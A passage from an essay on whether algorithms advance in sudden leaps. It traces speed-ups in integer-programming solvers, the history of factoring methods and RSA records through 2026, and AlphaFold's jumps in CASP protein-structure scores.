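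A cutting plane can avoid much of this work. Adding one-eighth of the building limit to one-quarter of the painting limit gives *x* + *y* ≤ 4.5. The carpenter can only make whole pieces of furniture, and so can make at most four. With the extra limit *x* + *y* ≤ 4, the linear program gives four tables without any branching. In 1958, Ralph Gomory published a general way to find such limits.

Commercial solvers hardly used cutting planes for the next forty years. In the 1980s, two groups of researchers added them to existing commercial codes and solved real problems that had seemed too hard, but the vendors changed their own products little. For version 6.5 in 1998, the CPLEX team set out to include as many of the published ideas as possible.

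Bixby tested the effect in 2007. He ran twelve CPLEX releases, from version 1.2 (1991) to version 11 (2007), on 1,892 real problems, using the same kind of machine for each release and a limit of 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours) per problem. He compared each release with the one before it by the geometric-mean speed-up on the problems that at least one of the two had solved. If a release failed to solve a problem, he counted its time as 30,000 seconds.

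The 1998 release was more than ten times faster than its predecessor. The second-largest gain, of nearly 5.5 times, came with version 3.0, when the dual simplex method matured. Together, the eleven gains multiply to a speed-up of about 29,000 times. Because speed-ups multiply, we calculate each one's share of the total from logarithms. The 1998 share is log 10 / log 29,000, or about 22%.

| Gain | Speed-up | Share of the total | Years of average progress |
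|---|---|---|---|
| Dual simplex matures (version 3.0) | 5.5 | 17% | 2.7 |
| Published theory added (version 6.5) | 10 | 22% | 3.6 |
| The other nine releases together | about 530 | 61% | 9.8 |

The jump of 1998 therefore falls well short of a leap, at least when measured against the average rate for the whole period. Strictly, a leap should be measured against the rate before it, which may have been lower. Bixby gives figures for two earlier gains, of 3.1 and 5.5 times, which multiply to 17 times in seven years, or 50% a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain is worth 5.7 years of progress. Other releases before 1998 brought further improvements, so the true number of years is lower.

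Users care about total running time, which is also what developers competed on, and by that measure the 1998 jump was not a leap. It counts as one only if the techniques specific to integer programming are measured separately. Before 1998, those techniques had barely improved, and almost all the gains came from solving the linear programs faster. If the techniques had been improving by 5% a year, a tenfold gain from them would equal 47 years of progress.

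The 1998 jump also came from many techniques released together. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which Bixby and Edward Rothberg switched off one type of cutting plane at a time. Performance fell most without Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, which date from 1960, but these were only one of the many techniques in the new release.

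### 29,000 times faster, or 68

Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of these CPLEX releases directly on 1,734 problems. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports a geometric-mean speed-up of 67.9 from that comparison. This is about 1/400 of Bixby's total.

Both calculations can be correct. Here is a made-up case with three releases, two problems and a limit of 1,000 seconds.

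| | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 1,000 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Problem B | unsolved | unsolved | 10 s |

Bixby's method leaves problem B out of the first comparison because neither release solves it, so release 2 counts as 100 times faster than release 1. In the second comparison, problem A shows no gain and problem B shows a hundredfold gain, so the geometric mean is 10. Multiplying the two steps gives a total speedup of 1,000, but comparing releases 1 and 3 directly gives 100 for each problem.

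Multiplying the steps inflates the total because each step uses a different set of problems and leaves out those that neither release can solve, instead of counting them as no progress. The direct comparison understates the total because the time limit caps the old release's solving time. If release 1 would have needed a year for problem B, the true gain on that problem is a factor of about three million, but the time limit reduces it to 100. This must have happened often in Lodi's test, since the old release solved only 15.0% of problems within 30,000 seconds and the new one solved 67.1%.

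The true average is above 67.9, but nobody knows whether it is above or below 29,000. Lodi's figure implies progress of 30% a year, which would make the tenfold jump of 1998 equal to 8.7 years of progress instead of 3.6. But that calculation mixes the two methods, and the tenfold figure may also be inflated. Koch and colleagues cite another direct comparison, between CPLEX versions from 1997 and 2002, which showed a speed-up of about 12 times over 758 problems. Either the 1998 release accounts for nearly all the progress in those five years, or a direct test of that release would have shown less than a tenfold gain.

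Koch and colleagues show how much a reported speed-up can depend on how it is measured. They compared solvers from around 2001 with solvers from 2020 on one set of integer programs. The speed-up was a factor of 37 with a time limit of one hour and 335 with a limit of 24 hours. When they also counted every failure as 100 times the limit, the same solvers showed a speed-up of 8,125. A speed-up factor for integer programming therefore means very little without its time limit and its rule for failures. A slide by Mittelmann (2019) in *Benchmarking Optimization Software* gives neither for its historic speed-up of one trillion.

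Measured speed also depends on the choice of problems. In 2018 Gurobi, a rival that Bixby had co-founded, claimed to be 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress, another commercial solver. It based these figures on 99 problems from a set of 240 that was meant to be used only as a whole. Gurobi apologized, but the owners of CPLEX and Xpress withdrew from Mittelmann's independent benchmarks, which had supplied the results. Gurobi withdrew too in 2024, according to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*.

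### From 2001 to 2020

For their main result, Koch and colleagues counted only problems that both generations of solvers could finish within 24 hours on the same modern computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest solver from each generation. They found that better algorithms had made linear programs about nine times faster to solve and integer programs about 50 times faster. Better hardware had made both about 20 times faster again.

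These gains amount to 12% a year for linear programs and 22% for integer programs. Progress on linear programs had slowed greatly, and Bixby reports essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms between 2004 and 2012. At 12% a year, a gain of about 3.1 times would count as a leap.

The speed-up of 50 leaves out the most impressive results. Even on the modern computer, the old solvers couldn't finish 149 of 240 recent integer programs within a day. The new solvers typically finished each of these in under two minutes. Most of the methods behind this improvement reduce the number of branches. For one problem, an old solver on an old computer examined 28,354 branches over 32 hours, while a new solver on a new computer finished in under three seconds without branching.

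Koch and colleagues didn't try to say how much each idea contributed. Companies keep their solvers' methods secret, and the parts of a solver interact too much for ablation to separate their effects neatly. The researchers also observe that each new idea helps with a smaller share of problems than the last.

### First-order methods on graphics processors

The newest approach, primal-dual hybrid gradient (PDHG), avoids solving systems of equations. It is a first-order method, meaning it uses only slopes to decide where to go next. It keeps a plan and a price for each limit. At each step, the solver makes more of whatever earns more than its hours cost and less of whatever doesn't. It then raises the price of hours the plan overuses and lowers the price of hours the plan leaves idle. The carpenter's prices settle at $75 for an hour of building and $50 for an hour of painting, so the hours cost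 exactly $500 for a table and $400 for a bench.

These steps are mostly multiplications and additions, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do thousands at a time. But PDHG approaches the exact answer slowly, so it needs many steps. Antonin Chambolle and Thomas Pock described the method in 2011 for problems such as image processing. PDLP, a solver for linear programs, followed in 2021, and a version for GPUs in 2023.

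According to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading solvers used GPUs as of 2020, because GPUs work best on dense tables of numbers and the tables in linear programs are mostly zeros. Gurobi still made a similar argument in 2023, but it now sells a solver that runs PDHG on a GPU.

Rothberg, another of Gurobi's founders, tested that solver on six kinds of artificial planning problem, generated by programs that a language model had written. PDHG on a GPU beat an interior-point method on a 64-core processor for two kinds of problem, lost for one and roughly tied for three (Rothberg 2026, *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms*). PDHG's advantage tends to grow with problem size. When a production-planning problem doubles in size, the total time for PDHG's steps roughly doubles, while the total for the interior-point method's steps roughly triples.

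The methods differed in accuracy. Rothberg cites measurements on 43 other problems, in which the largest violation of any limit was typically about 10⁻¹⁰ for the simplex method, 10⁻⁸ for the interior-point method and 10⁻⁴ for PDHG. For the carpenter, an error of 10⁻⁴ would be a third of a second too much painting, which is negligible. But branch and bound needs an exact corner so that the solver can quickly re-solve the problem after each split. Getting from a rough answer to a corner takes extra work, which is hard to divide among many processors. With that work included, PDHG won for only one kind of problem and lost for two. For gas networks, where PDHG had been ahead, neither method reached a corner.

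Mittelmann's benchmark of 65 linear programs, in slides updated in March 2026, shows similarly close results. The averages below count each unsolved problem as taking the full time limit.

| Solver | Hardware | Average time | Solved (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPT, GPU version | GPU | 21.2 s | 64 |
| cuOpt | GPU | 22.4 s | 62 |
| COPT | ordinary processor | 25.3 s | 65 |
| cuPDLPx (first-order) | GPU | 41.1 s | 61 |
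| PDLP (first-order) | ordinary processor | 421 s | 50 |

The best GPU solver was only 1.2 times faster than the best solver on an ordinary processor. On a newer GPU, an updated version of COPT took 15.1 seconds, which raises the advantage to 1.7 times. NVIDIA, which develops cuOpt, has advertised it as more than 5,000 times faster than solvers on ordinary processors, but no average in Mittelmann's table comes near that. However, different solvers do well on different problems. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* calculates that picking the best solver for each problem would be about three times faster than using any one solver for all of them.

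Results from biology are similar. *gpuGEM* (2026) describes a GPU solver for models of metabolism. The solver was 1.6 to 2.5 times faster than Gurobi on three of ten models, all of them large, but Gurobi was more than 100 times faster on one of the smaller models.

The biggest gains are on giant problems. One of these, zib03, has 29 million variables, and no solver could solve it when researchers published it in 2008. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) solved it with a first-order method in *D-PDLP*.

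| Year of report | Method and hardware | Time for zib03 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | CPLEX interior-point code, eight threads | 139 days |
| 2022 | Modern solver, 88 cores | 16.5 hours |
| 2026 | First-order method, one GPU | 13.5 minutes |
| 2026 | First-order method, eight GPUs | 3.4 minutes |

The first-order method on one GPU was 73 times faster than the solver on 88 cores, though its answer was probably less accurate. Koch and colleagues put the earlier improvement on this problem at a factor of 200 over ten years. At that rate, a 73-fold gain equals about eight years of progress, before subtracting the years in between. Even including the hardware's contribution, it isn't a leap. Extra GPUs help only with problems of this sort, and on the smallest test problems eight GPUs were slightly slower than one.

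How much of this is algorithmic progress depends on which machine we compare the algorithms on. On a CPU, PDLP was 17 times slower than COPT, so by that test the first-order idea was a step backwards for most problems. Rothberg found that a GPU runs PDHG's steps about 40 times faster than a small CPU does. Without GPUs, there would be little reason to use PDHG except on problems too large for the alternatives.

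The idea deserves more credit on a GPU, but older ideas benefit from the hardware too. *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (Montoison, Pacaud and colleagues, 2025) describes growing interest in running interior-point methods on GPUs, now that fast software exists for solving the equations there. NVIDIA's cuOpt has run an interior-point method and PDLP side by side in its benchmark entries.

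First-order methods have also improved on fixed hardware. Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) found that their solver, cuPDLPx, was 2.5 to 5 times faster than its predecessor, cuPDLP, on one collection of problems and 3 to 6.8 times faster on another, using the same GPU. The gains held at both low and high accuracy. They came from several changes, including longer steps, a new restart rule and a better way to balance the plan against the prices. Rewriting the program in a faster language added about 20%.

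Integer programming has so far gained little from GPUs. In another of Mittelmann's tests, cuOpt on a GPU found a workable solution to 225 of 233 integer programs, almost as many as the average commercial solver. But it proved its solution was the best in only 57 cases, compared with 180 for the average commercial solver.

### Was any of it a leap?

Neither linear nor integer programming has a confirmed leap from a single insight. The interior-point idea comes closest, since it can be stated in one sentence and was used to solve the zib03 problem when that problem was too large for the simplex method. But its contribution came over years, during which the simplex method also improved greatly. The 1998 release brought a much more sudden improvement, but it combined old ideas, and the gain was equal to a few years of ordinary progress.

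The evidence is weakest for the years just after 1984. AT&T kept its tests secret, and Bixby's measurements begin only in 1988, when the simplex method had already started to improve in response. If Karmarkar's program was 50 times faster than the best simplex codes of 1984 on some large problems, then there was a leap on those problems, but it was over before independent researchers could measure it.

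## Integer factoring: from continued fractions to the number field sieve

Factoring a whole number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, as in 8,051 = 83 × 97. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. RSA encryption, which protects many online systems, depends on this difficulty. Each RSA key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who could factor it could read messages encrypted with that key.

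For SAT solvers and integer programming, the size of a gain depended heavily on the choice of test problems. Factoring has a simpler measure, which is the number of digits in the largest hard number factored so far. Anyone can check a record by multiplying the factors. Carl Pomerance, who invented one of the main methods, recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996) that factoring a hard 20-digit number was barely possible in 1970. By 1980 people were routinely factoring 50-digit numbers, and by 1990 the record was 116 digits.

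### Two squares with the same remainder

The obvious way to factor a number is to try dividing it by every prime up to its square root. In a school contest in 1960, Pomerance had five minutes to factor 8,051 and lost too much time looking for a shortcut. The shortcut was to notice that 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Looking for a difference of squares is fast only when the two factors are close together.

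In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik found a more flexible version. To factor *n*, it can be enough to find two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. For *n* = 2,041, he could have started from three numbers whose squares are close to 2,041:

- 43² − 2,041 = −192 = −(2⁶ × 3)
- 45² − 2,041 = −16 = −2⁴
- 46² − 2,041 = 75 = 3 × 5²

None of the three differences is a square, but their product is 230,400, or 480². So (43 × 45 × 46)² leaves the same remainder as 480². The product in the brackets is 89,010, which leaves 1,247 when divided by 2,041. That makes

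$$1247^2-480^2=(1247-480)(1247+480)=767\times 1727$$

a multiple of 2,041. One prime factor of 2,041 divides 767 and the other divides 1,727. Euclid's ancient method for finding common factors quickly shows that 767 and 2,041 share the factor 13, so 2,041 = 13 × 157. Sometimes both primes divide the same bracket and the attempt fails, but at least half of all such pairs of squares work.

The example works because 192, 16 and 75 have no prime factor above 5. Mathematicians call numbers with only small prime factors smooth. John Brillhart and Michael Morrison turned Kraitchik's search into a systematic method. Their method fixes a list of small primes and collects slightly more smooth numbers than there are primes on the list. Some selection of those numbers must then multiply to a square, and linear algebra finds it. Most of the work goes into finding the smooth numbers, so a better method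 has to test candidates faster or make them smaller, since smaller numbers are more likely to be smooth.

### Four methods and their costs

The step counts below are approximate, for large *n*, with lower-order terms dropped. Here ln is the natural logarithm and *p* is the smallest prime factor of *n*.

| Method | Origin | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continued fractions | Lehmer and Powers, 1931; Morrison and Brillhart, 1970s | $\exp\sqrt{2\ln n\,\ln\ln n}$ |
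| Quadratic sieve | Pomerance, 1981 | $\exp\sqrt{\ln n\,\ln\ln n}$ |
| Elliptic curves | Hendrik Lenstra, 1985 | $\exp\sqrt{2\ln p\,\ln\ln p}$ |
| Number field sieve | Pollard, 1988; Buhler, Lenstra and Pomerance, 1990 | $\exp\left((64/9)^{1/3}(\ln n)^{1/3}(\ln\ln n)^{2/3}\right)$ |

The continued fraction method approximates the square root of *n* by ordinary fractions, and each fraction supplies a candidate smaller than most of Kraitchik's. The lecture slides *The Number Field Sieve* describe it as the first practical method for large numbers. Its first major success, factoring the 39-digit number 2¹²⁸ + 1, came about four decades after Lehmer and Powers proposed it.

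Pomerance instead made the testing faster. Dividing each candidate by every small prime wastes nearly all the effort, because almost no candidate is smooth. But the candidates that a given prime divides follow a regular pattern. In the example, *x*² − 2,041 is a multiple of 5 when *x* is 44, 46, 49, 51, 54, 56 and so on. A program can divide by 5 at those places in a long list of candidates and skip the rest. After it has done this for all the small primes and their powers, the entries reduced to 1 are the smooth ones.

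Pomerance worked out the advantage on paper, then struggled to get anyone to try the method. Many people who factored numbers were happy with continued fractions and expected Kraitchik's larger candidates to be too great a handicap. In 1982 he persuaded a team at Sandia National Laboratories to program the method on a Cray supercomputer, where it soon set records. One of the programmers, Jim Davis, found a way to switch to a new formula whenever the candidates grew too large. Another Sandia team had just built an encryption chip that relied on numbers of about 100 digits being too hard to factor, and had to scrap it.

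The elliptic curve method does arithmetic with points on a randomly chosen curve instead of looking for two squares. It finds a factor *p* if a certain number close to *p* is smooth. If that fails, the program tries another curve. Because the running time depends on *p* instead of *n*, the method is good at finding factors of up to about 30 digits inside much larger numbers. It has not set the records discussed here, because the two primes in an RSA number are each about half as long as the number.

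The number field sieve makes the candidates much smaller. In 1988 John Pollard circulated a letter showing how to factor numbers of a special form. For example, if *n* = 2⁵¹² + 1 and *m* = 2¹⁰³, then *m*⁵ + 8 = 8*n*, so *m* acts like a root of *x*⁵ + 8 when only remainders after division by *n* matter. A number field is a system of numbers that includes an actual root, α, of this polynomial. The program looks for pairs of small whole numbers *a* and *b* for which *a* − *bm* and *a* − *b*α are both smooth. It then picks a set of these pairs for which the *a* − *bm* values multiply to a square and so do the *a* − *b*α values. Replacing α with *m* turns the second square into an ordinary one with the same remainder as the first.

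In the quadratic sieve, the candidates have more than half as many digits as *n*, while in the number field sieve their digit count grows only as about the two-thirds power of the digit count of *n*.

Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and Mark Manasse used Pollard's method to finish factoring 2⁵¹² + 1 in 1990. The year before, Pomerance had estimated how long the method might take on numbers with no special form, if many technical obstacles could be removed, and was "astounded" by the result. By 1990 he, Joe Buhler and Hendrik Lenstra had removed the obstacles, using an idea from Leonard Adleman that greatly simplified one step. Even Adleman still considered this general method purely speculative. It set its first record for a number with no special form in 1996.

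### Why a better exponent left no jump

The quadratic sieve's cost depends mainly on the square root of ln *n*, and the number field sieve's on its cube root. That is a large improvement in theory, but its practical value depends on the size of the number. Putting numbers into the two formulas gives:

| Digits | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | Quadratic sieve, by 2.9 times |
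| 130 | 8.7 × 10¹⁷ | 6.8 × 10¹⁷ | Number field sieve, by 1.3 times |
| 250 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 × 10²³ | Number field sieve, by 270 times |

People had no reason to switch from the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve until the two were about equally fast, so the switch itself barely changed the size of number they could factor. It did make the record easier to extend from then on, because near 130 digits each extra digit adds about 21% to the running time of the quadratic sieve but only 15% to that of the number field sieve.

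Even the 270-fold advantage at 250 digits looks modest when measured in digits. With the computing power the number field sieve needs to factor a 250-digit number, the quadratic sieve could factor one of about 211 digits. Grace found that the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year from the 1970s to around 2010. At that rate, the 39-digit difference equals about seven years of progress, and it built up over more than two decades.

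These formulas are unreliable as estimates of running time. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), who factored RSA-240 and RSA-250, warn in *Comparing the Difficulty of Factorization and Discrete Logarithm* that the terms the formulas drop can easily outweigh an ordinary speed-up. Pomerance reports that the number field sieve factored a 130-digit number in about 15% of the time the quadratic sieve would have taken. That makes it nearly 7 times as fast, whereas the formulas predict 1.3 times. If the formulas understate the advantage by the same factor at 250 digits, the advantage there is worth about nine years instead of seven.

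The formulas are better at predicting how the computing time of a single method grows. They imply that the number field sieve takes 2.65 times as long for 250 digits as for 240. Boudot and colleagues needed about 1,000 core-years to factor RSA-240 (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). According to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), RSA-250 took roughly 2,700 core-years.

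### The records

In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of numbers for people to factor. Some are named after their length in decimal digits and others after their length in bits, so RSA-768 is smaller than RSA-240.

| Number | Digits | Year | Method | Reported work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 129 | 1994 | Quadratic sieve | Over 10¹⁷ steps in eight months |
| RSA-130 | 130 | 1996 | Number field sieve | About 15% of the quadratic sieve's time |
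| RSA-155 | 155 | 1999 | Number field sieve | About 8,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-768 | 232 | 2009 | Number field sieve | Almost two years on many hundreds of machines |
| RSA-240 | 240 | 2019 | Number field sieve | 1,000 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 250 | 2020 | Number field sieve | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 260 | 2026 | Number field sieve on GPUs | 4,900 GPU-days |
| RSA-896 | 270 | 2026 | Number field sieve on GPUs | About 30 GPU-years |

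A MIPS-year is a year's work for a computer that runs a million instructions per second. The units in the last column changed along with the machines, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better hardware and larger budgets. Grace found that the computing work behind each record had grown about ten-thousand-fold since 1990, but did not manage to determine how much of the progress came from hardware.

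In the 1970s, Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column published an estimate that factoring RSA-129 would take 40 quadrillion years. Factoring it with the quadratic sieve took eight months, because Arjen Lenstra and Manasse had found a way to share the work among volunteers' computers over the internet. This added computing power but did not make the algorithm more efficient.

Boudot and colleagues credit part of the saving in the 2019 and 2020 records to variants of the algorithm and well-chosen settings. They built a test system that predicted how the settings would affect the running time. They also used "folklore ideas" that specialists had known for some time, such as testing a whole batch of candidates for smoothness at once.

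Their clearest measurement is for a related problem, the discrete logarithm, which a version of the number field sieve solves. On similar hardware, their search for smooth numbers took 25% less time for a 795-bit problem than another team had reported for a 768-bit one in 2016. By the running-time formula, the larger problem should have taken about 2.2 times as much work. The software therefore became about three times as efficient in three and a half years, or roughly 37% better each year, without a new central idea.

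### Two records in September 2026

The record then stood for six and a half years, until Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on September 3, 2026. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, told Scientific American that he had expected RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250 (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*).

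Lu ran the number field sieve using a heavily optimised version of the RSA-250 team's software, with the most demanding steps moved to GPUs. kjfriedo also reports, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, that Cognition's AI coding agents helped write the GPU code and tune the settings. Lu estimates that the computing cost about $414,000 and that the sieving was around ten times cheaper than with the best previously public methods.

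Sixteen days later, Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reported using Anthropic's model Claude to factor a 270-digit number. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Claude adapted existing factoring software for GPUs, and the computation took ten days. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) also lists RSA-270, one bit shorter than RSA-896, as factored in 2026, and attributes all three results to faster engineering.

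The gain is small by the usual measure, even though two records were set in sixteen days. From 2009 to 2020 the record grew by about 1.8 digits a year. At that rate, the 20 digits gained by September 2026 equal 11 years of progress. Six and a half years had passed, so the jump put the record less than five years ahead of the trend. The tenfold saving in sieving isn't a leap either. At 37% a year, it equals about seven years of software progress, which is close to the time since RSA-250, and some of the saving came from the GPUs.

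In late November, a rumour spread that an AI company had found a much faster way to factor. It grew out of a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had major results relevant to code-breaking, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). Anthropic's result concerned lattice cryptography, which rests on a different mathematical problem from factoring. Constantin's *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai said the result wouldn't threaten today's encryption. On December 1, *Is RSA broken?* still listed the 2,048-bit keys in common use as unbroken. John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored* estimates that factoring such a key would take about 10¹⁰ times as much work as factoring RSA-260.

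### Shor's algorithm

In 1994 Peter Shor published a method that would factor such keys easily on a large quantum computer. It ends with the same step as Kraitchik's method. To factor 21, for example, we divide successive powers of 2 by 21. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is six. Half the period is three, and 2³ = 8. Since 8² and 1² leave the same remainder, (8 − 1)(8 + 1) is a multiple of 21, and 8 − 1 = 7 is a factor.

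For a large number, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can find it quickly by using interference between many possibilities. The number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the number of bits, reaching around 10¹⁰ for a 2,048-bit key. The formula for the number field sieve gives about 10³⁵ steps for the same key.

Shor's algorithm would be a large leap from a single insight if anyone could run it on keys of that size, but so far the gain is only theoretical. *Is RSA broken?* gives 21 as the largest number factored with the algorithm, and Cook says that quantum computers can't yet factor even 21 without cheating. The site also cites a 2025 estimate by Craig Gidney that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take fewer than a million imperfect qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer.

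Shor's factoring algorithm is 32 years old and still can't break RSA in practice, because it needs a large quantum computer that nobody has built. This delay has given people who work on encryption time to prepare, so few of them will be surprised when the algorithm becomes usable. The US standards agency NIST plans to deprecate RSA by 2030 and disallow it by 2035. An equally good method for ordinary computers could be used as soon as someone had programmed it.

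### No leap on ordinary computers

The quadratic sieve came closest to a leap from a single idea. Its central idea, finding smooth numbers with a sieve, can be stated in a sentence, and Pomerance credits it with doubling the length of the numbers that people could factor. The record had grown by about three digits a year in the 1970s, so the rise from roughly 50 digits in 1980 to 116 in 1990 equaled 22 years of progress at the earlier rate. That exceeds the threshold for a leap, but the gain was spread over a decade of intermediate records. In 1984, three years after Pomerance's idea, the Sandia team factored a 71-digit number, only about three years ahead of the old trend. Davis's improvement, supercomputers and internet volunteers all contributed to the later growth.

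The number field sieve was the deeper idea, but it took eight years and several more ideas to set a record for factoring a general number. It cut the running time for RSA-130 nearly sevenfold. That could still count as a leap if factoring programs had previously been improving by less than about 17% a year on fixed hardware, but nobody seems to have measured that rate. Measured by the number of digits that could be factored, the saving equaled about two years of progress.

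## Protein structure prediction: AlphaFold at CASP

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so biologists want to know it when they design a drug or study a harmful mutation. Reading the order of the amino acids is easy, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In structure prediction, a computer works out the shape from the order.

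A protein has too many possible shapes to try them all. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) cites an estimate that a chain of 100 amino acids would need about 10⁵² years to find its shape by random search. Most simple proteins fold in milliseconds to seconds.

### A blind test every two years

Checking a predicted shape requires a measurement of the real one. Since 1994, researchers have tested their programs every two years in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). The organisers find proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently measured but not released, and look for ones unlike the proteins with known shapes. They send out only the order of the amino acids, and teams typically have three weeks to predict the shape.

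The main score is the global distance test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that are within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions, then repeat this for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. The score is the average of the four percentages, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains. For example, percentages of 25, 45, 75 and 95 give a score of 60.

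*AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi 2020) gives a rough guide to the scale. A random prediction scores about 20, one with roughly the right overall shape about 50, and one with an accurate overall shape about 70. A score of 40 therefore usually means that parts of the shape are right but the whole is not. At 60, the overall shape is right but many details are wrong. At 90, even the small side branches of the chain are mostly in place. According to John Moult, one of CASP's founders, a score of around 90 is informally considered competitive with laboratory measurement (quoted in DeepMind 2020).

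Some proteins have a relative whose shape is already known, and a program can start from that shape and adjust it. CASP's hardest category, free modelling, contains proteins with no detectable relative of this kind.

### From 40 to 87 in four years

| Year | Contest | Best team's median score on the hardest targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2012 | CASP5–CASP10 | Roughly flat |
| 2014 | CASP11 | Slight rise |
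| 2016 | CASP12 | About 40 |
| 2018 | CASP13 | 58.9 (AlphaFold) |
| 2020 | CASP14 | 87.0 (AlphaFold 2) |

The descriptions of the early years come from AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), and the later scores from Bouatta and colleagues. Scores over all targets followed a similar path. Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* puts the best median at 47 in 1994 and about 60 in 2002. The best median stayed near 60 until DeepMind entered in 2018. The first AlphaFold reached 68.5 and AlphaFold 2 reached 92.4.

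The first AlphaFold gave the best prediction for about a third of the targets, and AlphaFold 2 did so for 88 of 97. AlphaFold 2's typical error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team. After two years of failing to work out a structure from its own measurements, one laboratory solved it in an afternoon using AlphaFold 2's prediction.

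The number of years of progress that AlphaFold's gain represents depends heavily on which earlier trend it is compared with. Random predictions score about 20, so the best score on the hardest targets can't have risen by much more than 20 points between 1994 and 2016, or 0.9 points a year. At that rate, AlphaFold's gain of 18.9 points equals 21 years of progress, or a jump of 19 years after subtracting the two years between contests. The same calculation for all targets uses a rate of 0.6 points a year.

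AlQuraishi compared the first AlphaFold with the much faster progress between 2012 and 2016, and found that it delivered about 1.8 contests' worth of improvement at once. CASP is held every two years, so this was 3.6 years of progress in two years, a jump of only 1.6 years. AlphaFold 2's gain was about 1.5 times as large, equivalent to 5.4 years of progress, or a jump of 3.4 years.

| Earlier trend | Jump in 2018 | Jump in 2020 |
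|---|---|---|
| Hardest targets, 1994–2016 | At least 19 years | At least 29 years |
| All targets, 1994–2016 | 12 years | 38 years |
| Hardest targets, 2012–2016 | 1.6 years | 3.4 years |
| Hardest targets, 2016–2018 | – | 1 year |

Both jumps count as leaps when measured against the long trend, but not against the recent one. The recent trends rest on two or three contests each, and AlQuraishi advises taking his with "a mountainful of salt". The latest of them, if continued, would also have carried the score past its maximum of 100 by the 2024 contest. The long trend's weakness is that it averages eight years of steady improvement with more than a decade of almost none. From 1994 to 2002 the score over all targets rose by 1.6 points a year. At that rate it would have reached 89 by 2020, only slightly below AlphaFold 2's score, so in that sense AlphaFold 2 mostly made up for the years of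 little progress.

Target difficulty also varies between contests, but easier targets can't explain the 2020 jump, because the organisers judged that year's targets harder than those of the previous few contests.

### Amino acids that change together

The rise before DeepMind's arrival came mainly from one idea. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation changes one, the other often has to change too, or the protein falls apart. Biologists call this co-evolution. A program can line up versions of the same protein from many species and look for positions that change together. Those positions are probably close in the folded shape, even if they are far apart along the chain.

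According to Carlos Outeiral's *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), researchers first proposed using co-evolution in 1994, but it hardly worked for a long time. If amino acid A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, and early programs mistook them for a touching pair. Around 2011, the research groups of Chris Sander and Debora Marks, and that of David Jones, began using statistical models that separate direct links from indirect ones.

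These methods needed large numbers of related sequences, which most of the hardest targets in 2014 lacked. Their benefit was clear by 2016. Some of it came from more data rather than better methods, and Outeiral notes that some researchers attribute most of the decade's improvement in predicting contacts to the growth of sequence databases.

The next advance was to apply deep neural networks. In 2016, Jinbo Xu's group applied the kind of network used for image recognition to the whole map of possible contacts at once, so that evidence about one pair could help predict another. AlQuraishi considers this the closest the field came to an equivalent of the moment when deep learning first beat older methods at image recognition. A few weeks before the 2018 results, Xu released a paper on predicting the distance between each pair rather than just whether they touch.

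The first AlphaFold also predicted distances, though DeepMind's team apparently didn't know of Xu's work. For each pair of amino acids, the program estimated how likely every possible distance was, and it used all these estimates instead of only the most likely distance. It combined them into a smooth score that was lower for more plausible shapes, then adjusted the shape step by step to reduce the score. The team had started with a more complicated way of assembling the shape, and discovered halfway through the contest that this simple one was enough.

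AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from these simple ideas and half from careful engineering of the network. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, also improved, almost exactly in line with the recent trend, so about half of the 2018 jump would have happened without DeepMind.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind then replaced almost the whole program. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes in related sequences and predicts the position of every non-hydrogen atom.

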